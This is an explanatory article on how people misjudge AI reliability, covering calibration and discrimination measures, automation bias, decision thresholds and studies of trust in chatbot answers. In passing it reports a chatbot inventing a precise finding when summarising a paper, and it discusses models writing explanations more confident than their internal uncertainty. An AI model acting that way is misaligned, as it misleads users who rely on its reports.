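# How people overestimate AI systems and misuse their probabilistic output in decisions

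## What does it mean to judge an AI system's reliability correctly?

People who use an AI system estimate how likely an answer is to be right, then use that estimate to decide what to do. Psychologists, medical statisticians, and engineers of cockpits and control rooms studied both steps long before chatbots existed, and most of the measures used today come from their work.

A person whose calf has ached for three days asks a chatbot whether they need to see a doctor. The reply spends several paragraphs explaining muscle strain and recommends rest. It may well be correct, but the person asked because they didn't know, so they have little knowledge to check it against. They still have to decide whether to book an appointment.

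A chatbot of this kind runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one, often partly at random, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Two people who type the same question can therefore get different answers.

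These probabilities also hold some information about accuracy. When a model is asked to answer a multiple-choice question with a letter, a researcher can read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D and take the highest as the model's confidence in its answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reported that the largest models it tested were well calibrated on such questions, so that options with a probability of 80% were right about 80% of the time. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured confidence in short free-form answers by giving the model its own answer, asking whether it was true or false, and reading off the probability of "true". A four-paragraph reply about a sore calf makes many claims, so no single probability of this kind applies to the whole reply.

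Users usually don't see the model's internal probability. In an invented example from Steyvers and colleagues, the model's confidence is 46%, but the reader, who sees only a fluent explanation, estimates it at 95%. Other replies include a hedge, such as "I am somewhat sure", or a number, either because the user asked for one or because the designers built the system to give one, as with a medical risk calculator. A percentage that a chatbot writes may differ from its internal probability, and *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes such self-reported figures as often mis-scaled. Asking the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree gives another signal, but it is coarse, since with five tries it can only move in steps of 20 percentage points. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026)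 scores internal probabilities, written numbers, verbal hedges and repeated sampling as separate methods, and a user who sees one should not assume it can substitute for the others.

### Three beliefs that can be too high

The person with the sore calf may overestimate how well chatbots answer medical questions in general. They may also overestimate the chance that this particular reply is right; researchers call their estimate of that chance "human confidence." After deciding, they may overestimate how well they did with the chatbot's help.

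People can easily be right about a model's overall accuracy but wrong about a single answer or their own performance. Somebody can know that a model answers 90% of medical questions correctly and have no idea whether today's reply belongs to the other 10%. Somebody else can judge each reply sensibly but overestimate their own performance, because a clear explanation leaves them feeling that they have understood. Researchers need to test each belief separately by asking people to forecast the model's score on a set of tasks, give a probability that each answer is correct, and estimate their own score for comparison with the real one. Evidence that people get one of these wrong does not show that they get the others wrong.

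### Calibration and discrimination

Two standards apply to a person's confidence in an AI system's individual answers. Calibration means that stated confidence matches actual accuracy, so that of the answers the person rates 80% likely to be right, 80% are right. Discrimination means that the person is more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, whatever their average confidence.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

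$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Here N is the number of answers, M the number of bins, |B_m| the number of answers in bin m, and acc and conf are the accuracy and the average confidence in that bin. The best possible score is zero, which means that accuracy equals average confidence in every bin.

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the curve, or AUC (some papers write AUROC). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence; the AUC is the share of such bets one would win. In symbols, with C for confidence, i running over the right answers and j over the wrong ones:

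$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{N_{\text{right}}\,N_{\text{wrong}}}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\Bigl[\mathbf{1}(C_i>C_j)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(C_i=C_j)\Bigr]$$

A value of 1 means that every right answer was given higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The half point for ties follows *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026). The formula that Steyvers and colleagues print gives no points for ties, so a person who states the same confidence every time would score 0 instead of 0.5.

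Suppose a chatbot answers ten questions and gets six right. Three users, Ana, Ben and Chloe, each estimate how likely each answer is to be right.

| Answer | Outcome | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| 2 | right | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| 3 | right | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| 4 | right | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| 5 | wrong | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| 6 | right | 60% | 60% | 30% |
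| 7 | right | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| 8 | wrong | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| 9 | wrong | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| 10 | wrong | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Average confidence | | 75% | 60% | 60% |
| ECE | | 0.15 | 0 | 0.30 |
| AUC | | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Ana rates five answers at 90% confidence and gets four right, a gap of 10 points. She rates the other five at 60% and gets two right, a gap of 20 points. Each bin holds half the answers, so her ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. For the AUC, her six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

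Ben says 60% every time. All his answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 60%, so his ECE is zero. All 24 of his pairs are ties, so his AUC is 12/24. He is perfectly calibrated, but his confidence ratings don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this a degenerate case, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that anyone can push the ECE toward zero by always stating the overall accuracy. Among people, this case is probably not rare. A user who has correctly learned how accurate a chatbot is in general, and applies that one figure to everything it produces, is doing the same thing as Ben.

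Chloe's average confidence also equals the chatbot's accuracy, but only because her errors cancel. Three of the five answers she rates at 90% are right, and so are three of the five she rates at 30%. She would appear well calibrated in a study that compared only averages, but not in one that used the ECE.

Ana's fault is easier to fix than Ben's. If she took ten points off every estimate, her ECE would fall to 0.05 and her AUC would not change, because AUC depends only on the order of the ratings. No such adjustment would help Ben, who needs some information about the individual answers. The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It reflects both qualities, and lower is better. Ana scores 0.225, Ben 0.24 and Chloe 0.33.

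Ten answers are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few to judge a real person. Even with 40 answers per participant, Steyvers and colleagues had to pool the participants to compute an ECE. They applied both measures to the model's internal confidence and to the confidence of people who read its explanations. They call the difference in calibration the calibration gap and the difference in discrimination the discrimination gap. The three older models they tested, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, had AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations had AUCs of about 0.59 to 0.60, closer to Ben's than to Ana's.

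### From what people believe to what they do

A wrong estimate does harm only when somebody acts on it. Overreliance means following AI output that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting or discounting output that is right. If Ben follows all ten answers, he overrelies on the four wrong ones, and if he rejects them all, he underrelies on the six right ones. Making him more or less cautious only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Ana can reduce both by following the answers she rates highly and checking the rest. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, therefore uses the term "appropriate reliance" only for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

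In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for overreliance on automation and "disuse" for its neglect. They observed that disuse commonly follows from false alarms, because designers set the alarm without considering how rare the fault is. If one reading in a thousand signals a real fault, an alarm that sounds on 1% of normal readings produces about ten false alarms for every true one, and operators learn to ignore it. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives an example of each error. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

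Automation bias is a specific kind of overreliance, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking other evidence. It leads to omission errors, where a person misses a problem that the aid failed to flag, and commission errors, where a person carries out a wrong instruction that other evidence contradicts. Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students steered a simulated aircraft and responded to 100 events on a map and a set of gauges. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended actions. They knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid recommended something the instruments contradicted, and students followed it an average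 of 3.92 times. Over all 100 events, however, students with the aid did better, with about 89 correct responses compared with 84 for students without it.

Skitka also asked the students who had the aid how reliable they thought it was. Their average estimate was about 81%, while its true reliability was 94%. They underrated the aid but still followed its mistakes. A researcher with only the questionnaire would have concluded that they trusted the aid too little.

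Trust and reliance should be measured separately because, as Lee and See write, trust guides reliance without completely determining it. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose, whereas reliance is an act. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or doubt it but follow it anyway because checking takes effort.

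*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on explainable AI, argues that trust is an attitude and should be measured with questionnaires, while reliance is a behaviour and should be measured by observing what people do. One measure of reliance is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from a first estimate toward the advice, as a fraction of the gap between the two. Someone who guesses 40, receives advice of 80 and settles on 50 has moved a quarter of the way.

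Even behaviour can mislead researchers if they record only the final answer. Raees and Papangelis note that a person who agrees with the AI may have followed it or may already have thought the same. Most of the experiments they reviewed therefore have people answer before seeing the advice, then let them revise. This procedure differs from ordinary use, since few people who open a chatbot write down their own answer first.

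### When a probability calls for action

How sure one needs to be before following an answer depends on what the possible mistakes cost. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces the medical version of this idea to a 1975 article by Pauker and Kassirer. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the formula. Treatment is worthwhile when the probability of disease exceeds

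$$P_t=\frac{1}{1+B/H}$$

where B is the net benefit of treating somebody who has the disease and H the net harm of treating somebody who does not.

Suppose the person with the sore calf considers a missed illness nine times as bad as a needless visit to the doctor, so the losses are 9 and 1. If p is the probability of an illness that needs a doctor, staying at home has an expected loss of 9p. Going has an expected loss of 1 − p, because the visit is needless only if there is no such illness. The two are equal at p = 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, so the person should go if p is above 10%.

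Now suppose the chatbot puts the probability of illness at 20%. Illness is unlikely, but a visit is still the better choice if missing an illness is nine times as bad as making a needless visit. Among 100 people in this position, staying at home would mean 20 missed illnesses, which are as bad as 180 needless visits, while going would mean only 80 needless visits. Someone who reads 20% as "probably not" and stays at home is implicitly using a threshold of 50%, which suits only decisions in which both mistakes are equally bad.

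The rule also applies when the chatbot gives no number. If it replies "you do not need a doctor" and the person thinks this is 85% likely to be right, they should make the appointment even though they believe the reply, because the remaining 15% is above the threshold. Experiments are harder to interpret because a study can count a sound decision as overreliance. This would happen if someone correctly put the risk at 5%, stayed at home and turned out to be ill, because they followed wrong advice. Only a pattern over many cases shows whether a person relies on AI badly.

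When a decision depends on whether a predicted risk exceeds a threshold, calibration matters, and the AUC does not measure it. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) imagine a model that predicts the risk of aggressive prostate cancer, then divide all its predictions by ten. The AUC stays the same because the patients are still ranked in the same order. But a man whose risk is 40% would be told it is 4% and would decline a biopsy he needs.

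The rule also lets us infer people's values from their behaviour. A doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one such cancer has a threshold of 10%, and so treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than a needless biopsy. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives a ratio of four for a man who accepts a biopsy only if his risk is at least 20%.

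The formula assumes that no further test is available, and that the probability of the disease and the value of the outcomes do not depend on each other. Djulbegovic and colleagues add that calculated thresholds often differ from the ones doctors seem to use, and other researchers have built versions that allow for regret. The probability used in the formula should also reflect everything the person knows, such as a recent injury they didn't mention to the chatbot. They would combine that information with the chatbot's figure using Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability on new evidence. The harms also differ from person to person. For somebody who loses a day's pay by seeing a doctor, the harm of a needless visit might be 3 instead of 1. The threshold then rises to 3/(3 + 9), or 25%, and the same output of 20% is a reason to stay at home.

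## How far do people overrate the answers of language models?

Steyvers and colleagues measured how closely people's confidence in a model's answers matches its accuracy. They recruited 301 native English speakers in the United States online, with a median age of 34. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Participants did not see the model's internal confidence.

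Two hundred participants read answers by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 to multiple-choice exam questions, which ranged from high-school to professional level. One question was what a moving cart and a stationary cart have in common after they collide and stick together (their velocity). After each estimate, these participants also chose their own answer. The other 101 read short answers to trivia questions by a small version of GPT-4o. They gave only estimates, because the researchers feared that people who had to answer the questions would look things up.

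### Estimates based on ordinary explanations

In the first experiment, 122 participants read explanations that the models wrote when simply asked for them. People overestimated the accuracy of all three models. For GPT-3.5, the expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.29, whether or not participants thought they knew the topic well. GPT-3.5 was right on about 52% of the questions they saw. Since the average overestimate can't exceed the ECE, participants' average estimate of its accuracy was at most about 81%.

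They also had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy on the chosen questions | AUC of model confidence | AUC of human confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 55% | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 50% | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | Trivia | 63% | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Since an AUC of 0.5 is chance, participants did only slightly better than guessing. The models contained information about their own errors that their explanations did not convey.

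When participants chose their own answers to the exam questions, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. Participants working with GPT-3.5 scored 51%, against 52% for the model, and those working with PaLM 2 scored 45%, against 47%. On the questions where they overruled the model, participants were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Although they overrated the models, they would have done slightly better by always following them, because their own judgment was even less reliable.

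### Longer and more confident explanations

For the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write nine versions of each explanation, combining three levels of confidence (not sure, somewhat sure and sure) with three formats (a long explanation, a short one and a bare statement with no reasons). GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, its short ones 34, and the bare statements about nine. The 179 participants saw one version for each question.

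The certainty an answer expressed strongly affected people's estimates. For every model and both kinds of question, they gave the lowest probabilities after "I am not sure" and the highest after "I am sure". They were also more confident after long explanations than after short ones, and more confident after short ones than after bare statements. The Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the data are if there is a difference than if there is none, was 25 for long against short explanations and over 100 for short explanations against bare statements.

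Long explanations did not help people judge the answers. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 favours the hypothesis that length made no difference. Both AUCs are below the 0.59 to 0.60 of the first experiment, probably because the researchers assigned the wording without regard to the model's confidence, so a participant could read "I am sure" above an answer in which the model had low confidence.

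The researchers then used their existing data to test what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They set two cut-offs, dividing the model's confidence into low, medium and high, and kept only the estimates in which a participant happened to have seen the matching phrase. For example, they kept an estimate made after "I am not sure" if the model's confidence was low and discarded it if the confidence was high. In the remaining data, people's confidence was better calibrated than in the first experiment and better separated right answers from wrong ones. The improvement in this separation, measured by AUC, was clear for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, with Bayes factors over 100, and less certain for PaLM 2, with a factor of about 6.

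Better judgements of the model did not improve participants' own accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. Someone who learns that the model is unsure about the two carts, but has forgotten their school physics, can only guess among the other options. Outside the laboratory, a doubtful reader can often seek help instead. The person with the sore calf who reads "I am not sure" can see a doctor without knowing what is wrong with the leg. The experiment gave participants no such option, so it could not measure the benefit of knowing when to seek help.

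### Would the result hold for other questions and newer models?

Steyvers and colleagues deliberately chose questions that the models often got wrong. They recorded GPT-3.5's and PaLM 2's confidence on 14,042 exam questions and GPT-4o's on 5,000 trivia questions, then picked about 350 for each model so that low and high confidence were roughly equally common. This was sensible, because testing how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones requires plenty of wrong answers. But it also made the models unusually unreliable in the study. A participant who knew how well GPT-3.5 did on ordinary questions and assumed the same here would have overestimated it without having any false belief about the model in general.

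The selection also affects the models' AUC. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers four-option questions, and its confidence is evenly spread between 25%, the lowest possible for its top choice, and 100%. It is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%, but only 30% of the time when its confidence is 30%. Its AUC over the whole range would be about 0.77, close to what GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 achieved. If the questions were selected so that its confidence was always between 90% and 95%, its AUC would be barely above 0.5. The gap of about 0.15 between models and people therefore applies to this mixture of easy and hard questions. Still, the participants saw the same mixture and noticed little of the difference between the easy and hard ones.

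Newer models answer more questions correctly, which can shrink the overestimate even if people get no better at spotting wrong answers. Someone who gives every answer an 80% chance of being right overrates a model that is right 52% of the time by 28 percentage points and underrates one that is right 95% of the time by 15. This person can't tell which answers are wrong in either case.

Newer models do not necessarily give better signals of their own errors either. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models to state their confidence on 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed published AUCs for model confidence and took 0.71 as typical, slightly below the figures for Steyvers's three models. In its simulation with that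 AUC, a model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful ones. A user who could see the model's confidence would face the same trade-off.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how people judge the answers of a more recent model, DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that writes a long series of intermediate steps (a reasoning trace) before it answers. The questions were mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants were high-school graduates, because the researchers wanted people who could follow an explanation but probably couldn't solve the problem. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Each of the five groups of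 25 people saw different material alongside the answers.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Explanation in favour of the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

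For yes-or-no judgements, the AUC is the average of the share of right answers that people accept and the share of wrong answers that they reject. It was between 0.53 and 0.60 in these five groups, so people told a reasoning model's right answers from its wrong ones no better than Steyvers's participants had with GPT-3.5. The comparison is rough because the problems differed and a yes or no carries less information than a percentage. The share of wrong answers was again artificially high, so we can't tell from this study how much people overrate DeepSeek R1 in ordinary use.

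### Explanations and tone as signs of correctness

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only the two-sided explanation helps people tell the difference. Their figures don't fully support this. The group that saw the full trace accepted about the same number of wrong answers as the group that saw no explanation, and it separated right from wrong as well as the group that read both sides. Each percentage also comes from only about 100 judgements, so a difference of less than about 14 points between two groups could easily be due to chance. The increases in acceptance of right answers, from 60% to 74% and 75%, just reach that size, but the changes for wrong answers are all much smaller. The idea that explanations raise acceptance of both has some support from an earlier experiment by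 Kim and others, cited by Palod and colleagues, in which explanations increased reliance on correct and incorrect answers.

Participants said that 56.5% of the reasoning traces helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 36% of the time when they did not. Calculations from the published figures show that the answers were right about 55% of the time with a helpful trace and 44% with an unhelpful one. People therefore treated a helpful trace as much stronger evidence of a right answer than it was. However, they rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided to agree with the answer.

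When a person writes polished, detailed prose, it is a reasonable sign that the content is reliable, since such prose usually takes some knowledge and effort to produce. A language model can write just as fluently when it is wrong. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, reviews the strategies people use to decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots pose a new problem. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes how the chatbot Claude summarised a research paper and reported that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper studied poetry workshops about environmental change, did not measure memory and contained no such figure. Illingworth noticed the error only because of having written the paper, and remarks that a precise number makes a sentence seem as if someone has checked it.

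Palod and colleagues found something similar on a small scale. Among people who saw no explanation, those who said they already knew how to solve a problem judged 80% of the answers correctly. Those who said they could not solve it judged 47% correctly, no better than guessing. Readers who don't know the subject have nothing to compare the answer with, so they have to go by how it is written.

A conversational tone can also make a false answer more believable. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list, and the assistant gave false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective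 than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational, but McVerry doesn't report the size of the effect. Since every participant received false information, the experiment also can't show whether a conversational style makes true answers more believable to the same degree.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found in *The Decision to Verify* that a warmer chatbot led people searching for information to agree more often with its wrong answers. Some users relied on the chatbot alone even though they had access to fact-checking tools.

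Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why a model that has some information about its own errors would still explain a doubtful answer so confidently. The first is that, after their initial training, chatbots are trained further on people's choices between replies. People tend to prefer longer and more detailed explanations, so this training may favour explanations that are more convincing than they should be. The second is that a model produces text by continuing what it has already written, so once it has written "the answer is C", the most probable continuation is an argument for C. Steyvers and colleagues did not test either suggestion.

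### What people say in surveys

Americans are much more cautious when pollsters ask them about AI in general. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,153 US adults in August 2025 for *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*. Among those who had seen these summaries, 53% had at least some trust in them, including only 6% who trusted them a lot, and 46% had little or no trust. Fortune (2024) reported a poll in which just 8% of Americans thought that chatbots' results were always or often based on fact.

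People show the same caution in some experiments. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people worked on questions with the help of a language model and rated their confidence in their own answers and in the AI's on a five-point scale. Those who saw the AI's answers without any uncertainty markings rated their own answers 4.28 on average and the AI's 3.24.

None of these figures shows that people underrate AI. "Some trust" doesn't correspond to a particular probability. One respondent might use it for a source that is right 70% of the time, and another for a source that is right 95% of the time. Without a number to compare with the system's accuracy, a survey can't show whether a person's trust is too high or too low. Respondents may also be thinking of something other than the accuracy of the answers, such as the conduct of the companies. Good Morning America reported a CNN poll from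 June 2026 in which 69% of Americans had little or no trust in AI companies to do the right thing. A person can distrust a company in this way and still believe its chatbot's answer about muscle strain.

Surveys are better at showing what people think a chatbot does when it answers. The Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 US adults in August 2025, and *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reanalysed their data. Asked what happens when someone puts a question to an AI chatbot, 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database. Only 28% chose the correct description, that it uses patterns it has learned to guess which words should come next. Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human in the background writes each answer. Regular users were no better informed, as 27% of them chose the correct description. About half of all respondents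 knew that "hallucination" means that an AI makes things up.

The reanalysis suggests that believing chatbots look up answers in a database leads people to trust them more than they should. This is plausible, because someone who believes this has reason to think that a precise figure such as 27% was once measured. But the poll's respondents did not judge any answers, so the poll can't show that people who hold this belief accept more false ones. The belief is also less wrong than it used to be, since many chatbots can now search the web before they reply.

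### Distrust in general and acceptance in particular

People can doubt chatbots in general and still accept most of what chatbots tell them. General doubt doesn't help them identify which answers are wrong, and a clear explanation makes each answer harder to suspect. Students in Skitka's flight simulator likewise underrated their monitoring aid but still followed most of its mistaken recommendations.

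Accepting a model's answer can also be sensible for someone who trusts it little. If a person thinks the model is right only half the time, but would be right only a third of the time on their own, they do better to take the model's answer. Steyvers's participants were in roughly this situation with the exam questions, so their agreement with the model in 82% of cases is weak evidence that they overrated it. The probabilities they stated are stronger evidence, because they could have set them as low as they liked without penalty.

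Checking takes time, and people differ in whether they do it. Yazan and colleagues found that some users always verified a chatbot's answers and others never did, depending on characteristics of the users. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, nearly half of the participants checked the health information when they had the option, and trust fell only among those who did. Averaging over such a group can make it look as if the same people both distrust the answers and accept them, when different people do each.

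Polls of the whole population include people who never have to decide whether to accept a chatbot's answer. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 51% did not use chatbots. Another 18% were extremely or very confident in their ability to use one, 22% were somewhat confident, and 8% had little or no confidence. Among users, almost 40% were therefore highly confident and about one in six had little or no confidence. Non-users may distrust chatbots more than users do, and a national poll counts their views even though they don't affect how often people accept a chatbot's answers.

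## How do people work out what a model can do, and where does this go wrong?

People who use a chatbot see only a small sample of what it can do. Someone who has watched it write a good cover letter and get a sum wrong has to guess whether it can summarise a contract. People make the same kind of guess about each other and are usually right. For example, a student who solves a hard algebra problem can almost certainly add fractions. Designers of school tests rely on this pattern when they estimate a pupil's ability from a few dozen questions.

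In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) studied what happens when people assume that an AI has a single level of ability within a field such as mathematics. In their model, people expect the chance of success on a task to rise with ability and fall with the task's difficulty. They therefore treat success on a hard task as stronger evidence of high ability than success on an easy one, and failure on an easy task as stronger evidence of low ability than failure on a hard one.

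The trouble is that people know which tasks are hard for humans but not which are hard for an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux assume that they use the first to fill in the second. If δᴴ(t) is the difficulty of task t for humans and δᴬ(t) its difficulty for the AI, the difficulty that people perceive is

$$\tilde{\delta}^{A}(t)=\lambda\,\delta^{H}(t)+(1-\lambda)\,\delta^{A}(t)$$

where λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 they know what is hard for the AI, and at λ = 1 they assume that whatever is hard for people is equally hard for the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux call this tendency human projection.

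### What one answer can do to an estimate

Suppose a parent wants to know how much of a child's maths homework a chatbot would get right. Half of the problems are easy for people and half are hard. The parent thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be strong or weak at maths. Based on how pupils perform, they assume that a strong chatbot would solve 99% of the easy problems and 51% of the hard ones, while a weak one would solve 80% of the easy problems and 10% of the hard ones. A strong chatbot would then get 75% of the homework right and a weak one 45%, so the parent starts with an estimate of 60%.

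The chatbot now gets an easy problem wrong. A strong chatbot would miss it 1% of the time and a weak one 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the chatbot is strong drops from 50% to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.20), or about 5%, and the parent's estimate for the homework drops to 46%.

But suppose the chatbot's success doesn't depend on how hard people find a problem, so that a strong chatbot solves 75% of both kinds of problem and a weak one solves 45% of both. The same failure should then lower the estimate only to 54%.

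| What the parent sees | Parent's estimate | Correct estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 60% | 60% |
| Failure on an easy problem | 46% | 54% |
| Failure on a hard problem | 56% | 54% |
| Success on an easy problem | 62% | 64% |
| Success on a hard problem | 70% | 64% |

When the chatbot fails an easy problem, the parent lowers their estimate of it by 14 points but should lower it by only 6. When the chatbot solves a hard problem, they raise their estimate by 10 points but should raise it by only 4. Their estimate is less accurate for the hard half of the homework, where it falls to 12% after the easy failure, while the correct figure is still 54%.

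### Mathematics problems that ChatGPT found equally hard

To test for projection, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for humans was a poor predictor of AI performance. They collected 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international school test, and measured the difficulty of each by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the average person. It failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty.

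They then asked 911 people to try ten of the problems and estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one. The average estimate was 80%, almost exactly right. However, people overestimated ChatGPT on the easiest problems, giving it a chance of around 90%, and underestimated it on the hardest, giving it 65%. An estimate of 82% for every problem would have been more accurate at both ends. A separate group of 222 people estimated how a random person would do, and their estimates fell about twice as steeply with difficulty.

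In a second part, participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving a hard problem, saw it succeed or fail on a different problem, and revised their estimate. The published regression results imply that success on a hard problem, one most people get wrong, raised estimates by about 13 points more than success on an easy problem, one most people get right. Failure on an easy problem lowered estimates by about 5 points more than failure on a hard one. Both effects are in the same direction as in the homework example, although the effect for failures is small.

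Without other information, human difficulty is a reasonable first guess at where a model will make mistakes. Nobody had told these participants that ChatGPT's mistakes were unrelated to human difficulty, so it would be harsh to call them irrational. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute projection to limited information, and they don't claim that newer models' mistakes are also unrelated to human difficulty. They found that people use human difficulty to predict a model's performance even where it doesn't help.

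### Giving the AI everything or nothing

Projection can also affect which tasks people hand over to AI. Suppose a manager has some tasks that are easy for people and some that are hard, and an AI beats people only at the hard ones. The manager should give the AI only the hard tasks. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that a manager who projects fully can't settle on this division. After seeing the AI beat people at the hard tasks, the manager concludes that it has more ability and must also be better at the easy ones, and hands those over too. But using no AI is always stable in their model, because a manager who never uses it never sees anything that could change their mind.

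They tested part of this with real choices. People had solved 78% of one set of problems and 23% of a harder set, while the AI's success rate was 66% on both. Each participant assigned 60 problems to a person or the AI, one at a time, and learned after each whether their pick had succeeded. They then decided who should do ten more problems of each kind. The best choice is to give people the easier problems and the AI the harder ones, for an expected 14.4 correct answers out of 20. Giving everything to the AI yields 13.2 and giving everything to people yields 10.1, so in this set-up refusing the AI lost many more correct answers than overusing it.

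Half of the 117 participants met the AI as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing. The other half met it as a "black box". The Morgan group was more likely to give the AI everything (34% compared with 15%) and less likely to choose the best division (55% compared with 73%). A human-like presentation may therefore lead people to expect human-like strengths and weaknesses. This fits older research, which *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* summarises, showing that people respond socially to technology they know is not human.

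The evidence for the best division is weaker than the evidence for overuse. In an earlier round with 309 people, participants also overused the black box less but did not make more good decisions, apparently because many misjudged which problems people found hard. The researchers then labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" and ran the smaller round, in which the improvement was only just statistically significant.

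### A parenting chatbot that misunderstands the question

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran an experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to one of a stock of answers that people have checked. The advice is therefore sound, but Dewey sometimes picks an answer to a different question.

Some of these misreadings look more human than others. Suppose a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. An answer about where to install the seat and an answer about brands of baby food are equally useless, but the second is much stranger because it isn't about car seats. The researchers found five pairs of real exchanges in which parents rated both answers about equally useless, but one misunderstanding was much more reasonable.

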